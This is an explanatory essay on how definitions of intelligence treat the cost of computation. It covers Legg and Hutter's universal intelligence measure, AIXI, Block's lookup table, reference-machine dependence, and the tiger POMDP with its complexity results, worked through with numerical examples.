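# Limited computation in definitions of intelligence, and the problem of choosing the best action

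## The best action, and how definitions of intelligence use it

Many definitions of intelligence describe an intelligent agent as one that takes the best action for its goals, or comes close to it. Computing which action is best takes time and memory. Some definitions ignore this, while others limit how much an agent may compute or subtract a penalty for computation from what the agent achieves. Economists have argued about the issue since at least 1955, when Herbert Simon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, set out to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that fits the computing capacities organisms have.

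No definition of intelligence has won general acceptance. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six representative families of definitions, including those based on IQ tests, learning efficiency and the optimisation of rewards. Limited computation poses the most difficulty for definitions based on reward optimisation, because finding the maximum reward requires computation.

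### A small choice, with numbers

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever receives those actions and returns new observations and, in some models, rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the two with a game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and the player guesses how many will land heads before they settle. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment.

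Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of the four show exactly one head. The expected utility of a guess is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns to them. Here it is the chance of being right times 100 cents. In general, the expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all possible outcomes o, where P is the probability and U the value of the outcome.

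| Guess | Expected value, fair coins | Expected value, coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No heads | 25 cents | 4 cents |
| One head | 50 cents | 32 cents |
| Two heads | 25 cents | 64 cents |

The member of a set with the highest value is the maximiser of that set, written argmax. The maximiser is "one head" with the fair coins and "two heads" with the biased coins, and it changes when the probability of heads is two thirds. Utility need not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella.

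A player who does not know whether the coins are fair needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess one, but switch to two if far more heads than tails turn up". Which has the higher expected utility depends on how probable the player thinks a bias is. The maximiser is now a policy, and there are many more policies than the three possible guesses.

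A policy specifies what an agent does, but not how it decides what to do. A program is a set of instructions that produces a policy when run on a particular machine, and many programs can produce the same policy. Suppose the game used 100 fair coins. One program could list all of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails, count the heads in each, and pick the most common total. Another could store the number 50 and print it. The two would behave identically if speed did not matter, but the programmer worked out the second program's answer beforehand.

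### Definitions that rest on success

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He conceded that researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. He did think that the amount of computation mattered. He argued, with chess programs as an example, that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. But his definition does not mention the amount of computation, so it does not rank an efficient program above an exhaustive one that reaches the same goals.

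McCarthy had been more doubtful in an earlier note, *Defining intelligence* (1983). He wrote that defining intelligence was not very fruitful for AI, which needed to identify separate mechanisms such as tree search and logical inference. He still tried to define it, suggesting that an intelligent entity is "good at" deciding what to do, assuming it has goals. He put "good at" in quotation marks to show that it was one of several terms he could explain only by using the others.

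In *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) start from the idea that a rational agent "does the right thing." As a first approximation, the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful, which leaves open how and when to judge success. In *What Is AI?*, a section of the textbook's fourth edition, they define a rational agent more exactly as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome.

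Legg and Hutter reached a similar conclusion by collecting ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists, and looking for what they had in common. Their summary is that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They define an agent mathematically as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and deliberately leave open how the agent produces those probabilities. It might use an algorithm, be a person pressing buttons, or follow a function that no computer could calculate.

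All of these definitions give a standard for judging behaviour but no procedure for meeting it. There are good reasons for this. *What Is AI?* points out that a person who recoils from a hot stove usually does better than one who deliberates first, so a definition that required reasoning would exclude some sensible behaviour. A standard based on outcomes is also precise and general, and designers can sometimes work backwards from it to an agent that provably meets it.

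Perfect rationality is a difficult standard because it requires always taking the action with the highest expected utility, with no allowance for the time needed to find it. It does not require knowing everything. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty banknotes and, for each one, asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by answering "yes". By the thirteenth round, the evidence favors "yes", but the player doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who gives that answer in that round. Legg and Hutter argue that "yes" is still the intelligent choice, and that a dull player who survives by answering "no" has only been lucky.

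Perfect rationality therefore allows for an agent's limited knowledge of the world, but not for the time it takes to choose an action. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because selecting an action requires computation and computation takes time. They blame reliance on this ideal for a wide gap between theory and practice in AI. The textbook's fourth edition agrees that perfect rationality is out of reach in complex environments, but defends it as a good starting point for theoretical analysis. The two positions are compatible, but they don't settle whether a designer who starts from the ideal and then simplifies it to save computation will get close to the best program that could have been written. Russell and Subramanian suspect not, but say they have not proved it.

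### Computable, tractable and feasible

"The agent cannot work out the best action" can mean that the problem is uncomputable, that it is intractable, or that the answer is infeasible. A problem is computable if some program gives the answer in finite time, however long. It is tractable if the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, n. Doubling n multiplies the work by four for a method that takes n² steps, but squares the work for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. An answer or a policy is feasible if a program on the given machine produces it in time to be used.

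Writers on complexity often use "feasible" to mean polynomial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, for instance, calls a problem "feasibly decidable" if a conventional Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve it in polynomial time. But a method can be polynomial without being practical to run, or practical without being polynomial. A method that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, yet on a problem of size 1,000 it needs 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 30 trillion years. A search through 2ⁿ cases is exponential, but when n is 20 there are only about a million cases, which the same machine could check almost at once.

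Games make good test cases because their rules define what counts as best. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a known shortcut, in which the player writes the size of each pile in binary, lines up the digits, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111) have an odd count in the last column, so the player to move can win by taking one match from any pile. All three of these moves are best, which shows that the best action need not be unique. The amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the number of digits, and the paper reports that a machine that played perfect Nim already existed.

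Chess has no known shortcut of this kind, but it does have best moves. Nothing depends on chance and both players see the whole board, so every position falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A best move is one that keeps the most favourable result the player can force. Shannon compared this classification to an existence theorem, because it guarantees that there is an answer but gives no practical way to find it.

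In principle, a player could find the best move in chess by listing every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends, as the rules ensure it must, and then working backwards, assuming that each side picks the continuation that suits it best. This would take far too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a White move and a Black reply together give roughly 10³ possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs then has 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that at one line per microsecond, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. The division actually gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

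Perfect chess is therefore computable. Tractability concerns how work grows with the size of a problem, so strictly speaking the term doesn't apply to an ordinary board, which has only one size. For chess generalised to a board of n by n squares, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play takes time exponential in n. On an ordinary board, the practical question is feasibility, and exhaustive search is not feasible. Better methods can skip many lines of play, so Shannon's figure is not a lower bound on the work of solving chess. Still, nobody has solved the game from its opening position, and no human or machine can be sure of finding a best move there in the time a game allows.

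Russell and Subramanian call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. They note that such a chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. While a program is still computing, the agent does nothing, and that inaction is part of its policy. The exhaustive chess program's policy therefore differs from the perfect one, because it makes no move before its time runs out and so loses to any beginner who moves in time.

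### Caps, charges and three questions

Definitions of intelligence commonly account for computation either by capping the time, memory or program length an agent may use, or by letting it compute as much as it likes and subtracting a penalty from its utility for the computation used. Russell and Subramanian's survey of earlier work includes both approaches. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs," which is a penalty. Abraham Neyman's 1985 theorem on repeated games caps the number of internal states a player may have.

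The coin game shows how differently a cap on computation and a charge for it work. The game already has a cap, because the player must guess before the coins settle and wins nothing if still calculating then. If a 30-cent charge for calculating replaces the deadline, the value of the calculation depends on how often the player can use its result. For one toss, a player who picks one of the three guesses at random is right a third of the time and expects about 33 cents, while a player who calculates expects 20 cents, which is 50 cents minus the charge. If the answer stays good for a second toss, calculating once brings in an expected 70 cents over the two rounds, against about 67 for guessing at random.

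In many real decisions, reasoning for longer can make the outcome worse because it delays action. *Computational Limits*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on computational agents, notes that there may be little use in spending 10 minutes to derive what was best 10 minutes ago. Its example uses an anytime algorithm, which can return its best answer so far whenever the agent needs it. The answer improves as the algorithm runs, but the penalty for waiting grows in proportion to the time. In this example, the agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it is worse off than if it had acted on its initial guess. A real agent usually cannot tell how much a little more reasoning would help, and trying to work that out also takes time.

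A chess clock can cap a player's thinking time for the whole game. The cap also acts as a penalty for using time on each move, because a minute used now is unavailable later. Whether a time limit acts as a cap or a penalty can therefore depend on whether one is judging a whole game or a single move.

Any definition that appeals to a best action can be examined with three questions:

1. Over what set is the best chosen?
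2. Is computation free, capped or charged for?
3. Who carries out the search for the maximiser?

The set of options may consist of actions, policies or programs, and this choice determines whether anything could meet the standard. If the set contains every policy one can write down mathematically, the best one may be impossible for any machine to run. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalls wanting a definition that "would necessarily have a solution," and he got one by restricting the set to the programs that a given finite machine can run. Even with a well-chosen set, a definition can ignore the amount of computation, treating a second of calculation and a week of it as equal if both end in the same action.

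Authors most often leave the third question unanswered. The agent may search while it acts, or a designer may have searched beforehand and stored the result. Shannon considered a chess machine that would look up the correct move in a dictionary of all positions, but dismissed it because there are about 10⁴³ positions. Such dictionaries now exist for endings with up to seven pieces, including kings. A program that consults one plays those endings perfectly with almost no computation of its own, because other computers worked out the results earlier, backwards from checkmate. Whether that earlier computation counts towards the program's intelligence depends on what the definition includes as part of the agent, and neither McCarthy's definition nor Legg and Hutter's specifies this.

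## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which puts no price on computation

Legg and Hutter turned their verbal summary of intelligence into a formula. An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, adds up how well the agent does in every environment of a very large set E, and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

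Here π is the agent's policy, K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. No term represents the time or memory the agent uses to choose its actions.

### Building the sum

In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The exchange has no fixed end, so the total reward could be infinite, and which of two agents has earned more can depend on when the rewards are added up. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that.

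A common remedy is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay. With a factor of 0.95 per cycle, an agent gains little by planning more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because some tasks need longer plans, and because each factor would give a different definition of intelligence. They instead allowed only reward-summable environments, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V then lies between 0 and 1, and the relative weight of early and later rewards depends on the environment.

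The set E contains every computable environment of this kind, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each possible observation and reward from the history so far. These environments can be random. For example, a very short program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though a short program generally can't reproduce the results of a long run of tosses.

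Since E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. If simpler environments have more weight, an agent that expects 10 will do better on average than one that expects 58.

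Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to specify has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 40. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

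One of the paper's examples has two actions, up and down, and no observations apart from the reward. The reward in cycle k is 2^(−k) if the agent's last two actions differed and zero if they were the same. The first reward can come in cycle 3, after the agent has taken two actions, so an agent that always alternates receives a total of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4. An agent that acts at random averages 1/8, and one that always chooses "up" gets nothing. If the shortest program for this environment were 20 bits long, perfect alternation would add 2^(−20) × 1/4, or about 0.00000024, to an agent's score.

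Legg and Hutter use this environment to compare two simple learning programs. One keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pairing of observation and action, but it cannot learn to alternate because the table does not record its previous action. The other keeps statistics on the last two cycles, so it can learn to alternate. In another example, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting, but only a learner that plans two cycles ahead will reliably climb. In both examples, the better learner stores or calculates more than the simpler one. Its score rises with the extra reward, and the formula subtracts nothing for the extra memory or computation.

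The weighting can also produce odd rankings. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with an agent that can learn only to predict endless strings of zeros or endless strings of ones. Deep Blue scores lower because it can only play chess, which takes a much longer program to specify than either string. Legg concedes that Deep Blue intuitively seems more intelligent.

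### Time between moves

Legg and Hutter number signals by their place in the sequence. The environment produces the seventh observation only after the sixth action, however long the agent takes to choose that action. Suppose one program takes a second to choose each action and another takes a million years, but both choose the same action for every history. They have the same policy, so they have the same V in every environment and the same universal intelligence.

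In the two-coin game, the player has to guess before the coins settle. In Legg and Hutter's formal version, the result of each toss comes after the guess, so no guess can be late. A modeller could restore the deadline by adding a "wait" action and letting the coins settle if the agent waits too long. A slow program's waits would then be part of its policy and lower its score, as with the exhaustive chess program. But the number of waits depends on the speed of the machine running the program, and universal intelligence is defined for policies without specifying the machine that runs them.

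The measure therefore covers every policy, including those that no computer could follow. It does not penalise computation, and the policy with the highest score exists by definition, whether or not anyone can find it. That policy is AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run exactly. Legg points out that AIXI's score is an upper limit on the intelligence of all future machines, however powerful their hardware. This limit is useful for theory, but does not help a designer decide which of two programs to run on the computer available.

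Universal intelligence also can't be calculated exactly by any program, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence have no significant regularity of any kind. Testers can check for only some regularities, but if the definition ruled out only those, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every test and would have to count as random.

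### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention limited resources. One, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong." If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, a definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They made a similar objection to W. D. Smith's proposal to test agents only on problems solvable in polynomial time. An agent that could sometimes solve harder problems would surely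 be more intelligent, they say, and a definition should not rule that out.

These are good reasons not to penalize an agent for the size of its hardware, but less convincing reasons to ignore how long it takes to answer. All real agents may have limited resources, but some respond much faster than others, and a definition can count or ignore that difference. One rat might solve the same problems as a person in minutes, and another in decades. Their brain size may be irrelevant, but the slow rat would starve before solving its first problem unless its environment paused until it answered.

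Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI, but they treat this efficiency as a separate property from intelligence. Their measure does penalise an agent that needs many cycles to learn, because it misses rewards in the meantime. In his thesis, Legg remarks that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work without requiring much intelligence. An agent that tries them out in the environment loses reward with each failed attempt, but its score does not suffer if it simulates the same attempts internally between two moves.

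Legg acknowledges that the theory behind universal agents assumes infinite computational resources, which greatly simplifies the mathematics but means nobody can implement the models directly.

### Block's lookup table

If only behaviour counts, it should not matter whether an agent calculates its answers or reads them from a list. The philosopher Ned Block used this point against the Turing test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A machine passes that test if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. This machine would pass the test, but Block concluded that all the intelligence it displayed would belong to the programmers who had compiled the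 conversations.

The usual reply is that no such table could physically exist. Legg and Hutter report that people predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. That gives roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of 1,000 characters, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So nobody will ever be fooled by Block's machine, but this does not refute him. He asked whether intelligent behaviour is enough to prove intelligence, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. The reply also relies on limited memory, one of the resources Legg and Hutter leave out of their definition.

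Legg and Hutter do not use this reply themselves. They acknowledge that Block's objection applies to their measure, as it does to any test based solely on behaviour. They answer that an agent is intelligent if it succeeds across a huge range of environments, and that they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They attribute another response to David Dowe and a co-author, which is to require that a machine hold a compressed representation of its subject. That would exclude the table, but it would also mean judging agents by what is inside them as well as by what they do.

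Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that lookup tables can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so everything after a certain number of steps contributes very little. A table can store AIXI's action for every history up to that point and repeat an arbitrary action afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a table covering 90 steps comes within 0.01 of the maximum. Even if the environment can send only two signals, the table needs about 10²⁷ entries. The proof shows that such a table exists but not how to fill it in, because no program can compute AIXI's choices in general.

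### The reference machine and Occam's razor

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of reference machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to an object's complexity. This makes little difference for an object with a very long description, but ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how their measure ranks agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

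Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which the agent receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if its first action is α, and 0 if it is β. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divide the remaining 0.1% among all computable environments in the usual proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the scheme meets the formal requirements. A policy then scores above 0.999 if it begins with α and below 0.001 if it begins with β. If α means "do nothing", an agent that never does anything gets a nearly perfect intelligence score. The same method can put AIXI near the bottom, as long as AIXI uses the ordinary weights and the special environment gives no reward after whichever action AIXI takes first.

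More generally, Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy there is a reference machine that puts the policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes. They call the machines used in their proofs unnatural, but say that nobody has found a satisfactory rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. One idea is to require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The requirement also might not exclude much, because reducing all ordinary environments to 0.1% of their former weight takes only about ten extra bits per program.

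A universal intelligence score therefore has no meaning until one specifies the machine it refers to. Leike and Hutter conclude that the scores and AIXI's claimed optimality depend on the choice of machine. This does not show that the machines people would actually choose give absurd results.

Fixing the machine still leaves open why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, science suggests that simplicity and complexity exist side by side, as when particles combine into molecules and planets.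 They accept that simplicity can be a precise and useful idea for comparing algorithms by how much computation they need.

The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, since Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the reference machine is fixed. The second objection is harder to answer. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and weights with a finite sum must eventually shrink towards zero. But this does not explain why each additional bit should halve the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, makes the related complaint that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex. Each of these more complex environments has a weight below 10⁻³⁰, but there are very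 many of them, so their combined influence depends on the reference machine.

### Attempts to let time in

For a practical test based on their definition, Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that includes computation time, such as Leonid Levin's Kt. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so running a thousand times longer adds about ten bits. Kt is computable, and José Hernández-Orallo had already used it in the C-test, a set of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. In one, which has a complexity of 9, the solver must find the letter that follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). But using Kt in the formula for universal intelligence accounts only for the time needed to run the environment, and still sets no limit on how long the agent can think.

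Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a working version of the measure in *An approximation of the universal intelligence measure* (2013). They generated random programs in a small programming language, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards that several learning algorithms earned in them. Generating short programs more often than long ones replaced the weights in the original formula. They also stopped environment programs that ran for too long in a single cycle. This cap makes testing possible, but it again applies to the environment, so a slow agent makes the experiment take longer without lowering its own score.

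*Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, proposed an "anytime" intelligence test that takes the agent's speed into account. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test begins with simple environments and short sessions, and moves to harder environments if the agent does well. Each session lasts for a fixed amount of physical time, so a slow agent has fewer chances to act. An agent could protect a simple average of its rewards by doing nothing after one lucky move, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adjusted the average to prevent this. The same policy can get different scores on a fast and a slow computer, so the score measures a program together with the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this by ignoring speed.

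Researchers still use universal intelligence in 2026, but mainly as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. The report places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human and artificial superintelligence (ASI) far above it, with AIXI as the theoretical endpoint. It does not calculate a score for either level, and it describes its use of the measure as "not literal."

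Their informal standard for ASI does include time. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would have to outperform such groups reliably, and Genewein and colleagues add that it would also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more." A system that matched the experts' answers but took a century over each would fail this standard, although it would have the same universal intelligence as a system that gave them in a day.

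## The tiger problem and the difficulty of computing a best action

Legg and Hutter's measure ranks policies but doesn't account for how anyone would find a good one. Finding the best policy can be hard even when the agent knows every rule of its environment and few things can happen in it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a small case that has become a standard example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points if it opens the door to the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door to the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

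The tiger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the environment is in one of a set of states, and each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. The agent never sees the state directly and has to infer it from observations that may be misleading. The tiger problem has two states (tiger left and tiger right), three actions and two observations.

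### From sounds to beliefs

An agent's belief state is the probability it gives to each possible state of the environment. Here one number is enough: b, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. When the agent hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b))

One sound from the left raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. A sound from the right cancels a sound from the left, so only the difference between the two counts matters. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly calculated belief state holds everything in the agent's history useful for choosing its next action.

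Opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 10b − 100(1 − b), which simplifies to 110b − 100.

| Lead of left sounds over right sounds | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one sound, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but the expected reward for opening a door is negative until it hears a second sound that agrees. Whether it should then listen a third time depends on whether the game continues after a door is opened. If the game ends there, the agent should listen until one side leads by three sounds, which yields about 5.2 on average after subtracting the penalty for listening, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. If the game repeats, listening also delays the next reward, so a lead of two is better over many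 rounds, averaging about 1.08 per step compared with 0.98 for a lead of three. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for the repeating game with discounted rewards is also to listen until one side leads by two. If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent needs a lead of five.

An agent can follow the rule "wait for a lead of two" with a counter and no probabilities, but finding the rule took more calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues' program calculated the best plans for one step, then for two, and so on, and the pattern behind the rule first appeared at 56 steps. The model gives the agent a penalty for each observation but none for calculation, whether by the agent or the designer. Penalizing calculation raises the further problem of deciding how long to deliberate.

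### Counting the plans

A plan for the tiger problem must specify an action after every sequence of sounds. A three-step plan needs one first action, two second actions (one for each sound) and four third actions. That makes seven choices with three options each, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 plans. A plan for T steps contains 2^T − 1 choices, so the number of plans is 3^(2^T − 1). There are about 14 million plans for four steps, 6 × 10¹⁴ for five and 10⁴⁸⁸ for ten. Shannon's estimate for the number of lines of play in chess is far smaller, at 10¹²⁰.

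If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5, the best three-step plan is to listen twice, then open the other door if both sounds came from the same side and listen again if they didn't. The sounds agree 74.5% of the time, so the plan's expected value is 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 − 2, or about 2.7. With two steps left, opening a door first is never better than listening first, however sure the agent is, because opening a door moves the tiger and leaves the agent with one step and no idea where the tiger is.

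Planners need only five of the 27 two-step plans, because for every possible belief, one of those five is best. A best three-step plan can always continue with one of the five after each sound, which leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187. Kaelbling and colleagues' method, the witness algorithm, works without generating all of these candidates. But their experiments suggested that it became impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations. Using approximations, they found a very good solution to a robot navigation problem with 89 states, but they could not guarantee that it was the best.

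### What complexity theory proves

The tiger problem is small, and a clever method might make larger problems manageable too. Complexity theorists have studied the limits of such methods, both for working out what an agent should believe and for working out what it should do.

Updating a belief is easy with two states, but many problems involve many variables, and 50 yes-or-no variables already give about 10¹⁵ states. A Bayesian network describes such a world compactly by listing, for each variable, how its probabilities depend on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem,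 and most researchers believe none exists, though this remains unproved.

Approximate answers are also hard to compute in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to calculate the probability of an event, given some evidence, to within any fixed error smaller than one half. An agent can guarantee an error of at most one half by always answering "0.5". Both results allow networks of any shape. In tree-shaped networks, exact calculation takes only polynomial time.

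Choosing actions can be hard even when the model lists every state explicitly. If the agent can see the current state, it can find a best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. The tiger problem, for example, would be trivial if the agent could see behind the doors. For agents that cannot see the state, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Observations are part of the reason planning is so hard. A plan without observations is a short list of actions whose value a computer can quickly check, but a plan that depends on observations branches at every step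 and may take exponential space to write out.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for the question of whether any plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that their proof already applies to agents that receive no observations, and extends the result to POMDPs with an infinite horizon and undiscounted rewards. With discounted rewards, however, the best finite plan comes as close as one likes to the best possible value if it is long enough.

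### Planning as inference

Some researchers treat planning as an inference problem. They add a variable called "success" to the model, assume the agent has observed success, and use Bayes' theorem to infer which actions it probably took.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has one action left and believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The rewards can be rescaled to serve as probabilities of success, with 0 for opening the tiger's door, 0.9 for listening and 1 for opening the other door. Listening then succeeds with probability 0.9, and opening either door succeeds with probability 0.5. If all three actions are equally likely beforehand, their probabilities given success are about 0.47 for listening and 0.26 for each door. Listening is therefore the most probable action given success, and it also has the highest expected utility.

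This agreement is guaranteed under three conditions:

- every plan is equally likely beforehand;
- the probability of success rises in a straight line with utility;
- the agent adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes of each plan, then takes the most probable plan.

The probability of a plan given success is then proportional to its expected utility, computed from the rescaled values. Without these conditions, the method can select a plan with lower expected utility. An agent that draws its action at random from the inferred probabilities opens a door 53% of the time. An agent that looks for the most probable combination of action and tiger position also opens a door, because it picks a favorable tiger position along with its action. Opening the left door with the tiger on the right scores 0.5 × 1, while listening with the tiger on the right scores 0.5 × 0.9.

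Many versions make the probability of success proportional to exp(λR), where R is the total reward and λ is a constant. This suits problems with many steps, because adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) analyse the resulting objective, (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the expected reward, and larger values of λ favour gambles. In the tiger problem with λ at 0.1, opening a random door scores about +3.1 and listening scores −1, so the agent opens a door. If every plan had a certain outcome, λ would not affect how the plans rank.

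Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also show that the literature uses "planning as inference" for several different calculations. One of them, marginal MAP, finds the best list of actions fixed in advance. In the three-step tiger problem, the fixed list with the highest expected reward is to listen three times, for a total of −3, compared with 2.7 for the best contingent plan. The fixed list does worse because the choice of door cannot depend on the sounds. Ordinary marginal inference has a different flaw, which is that it averages over the agent's later actions instead of assuming the best ones. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods are adequate only when the environment contains little randomness.

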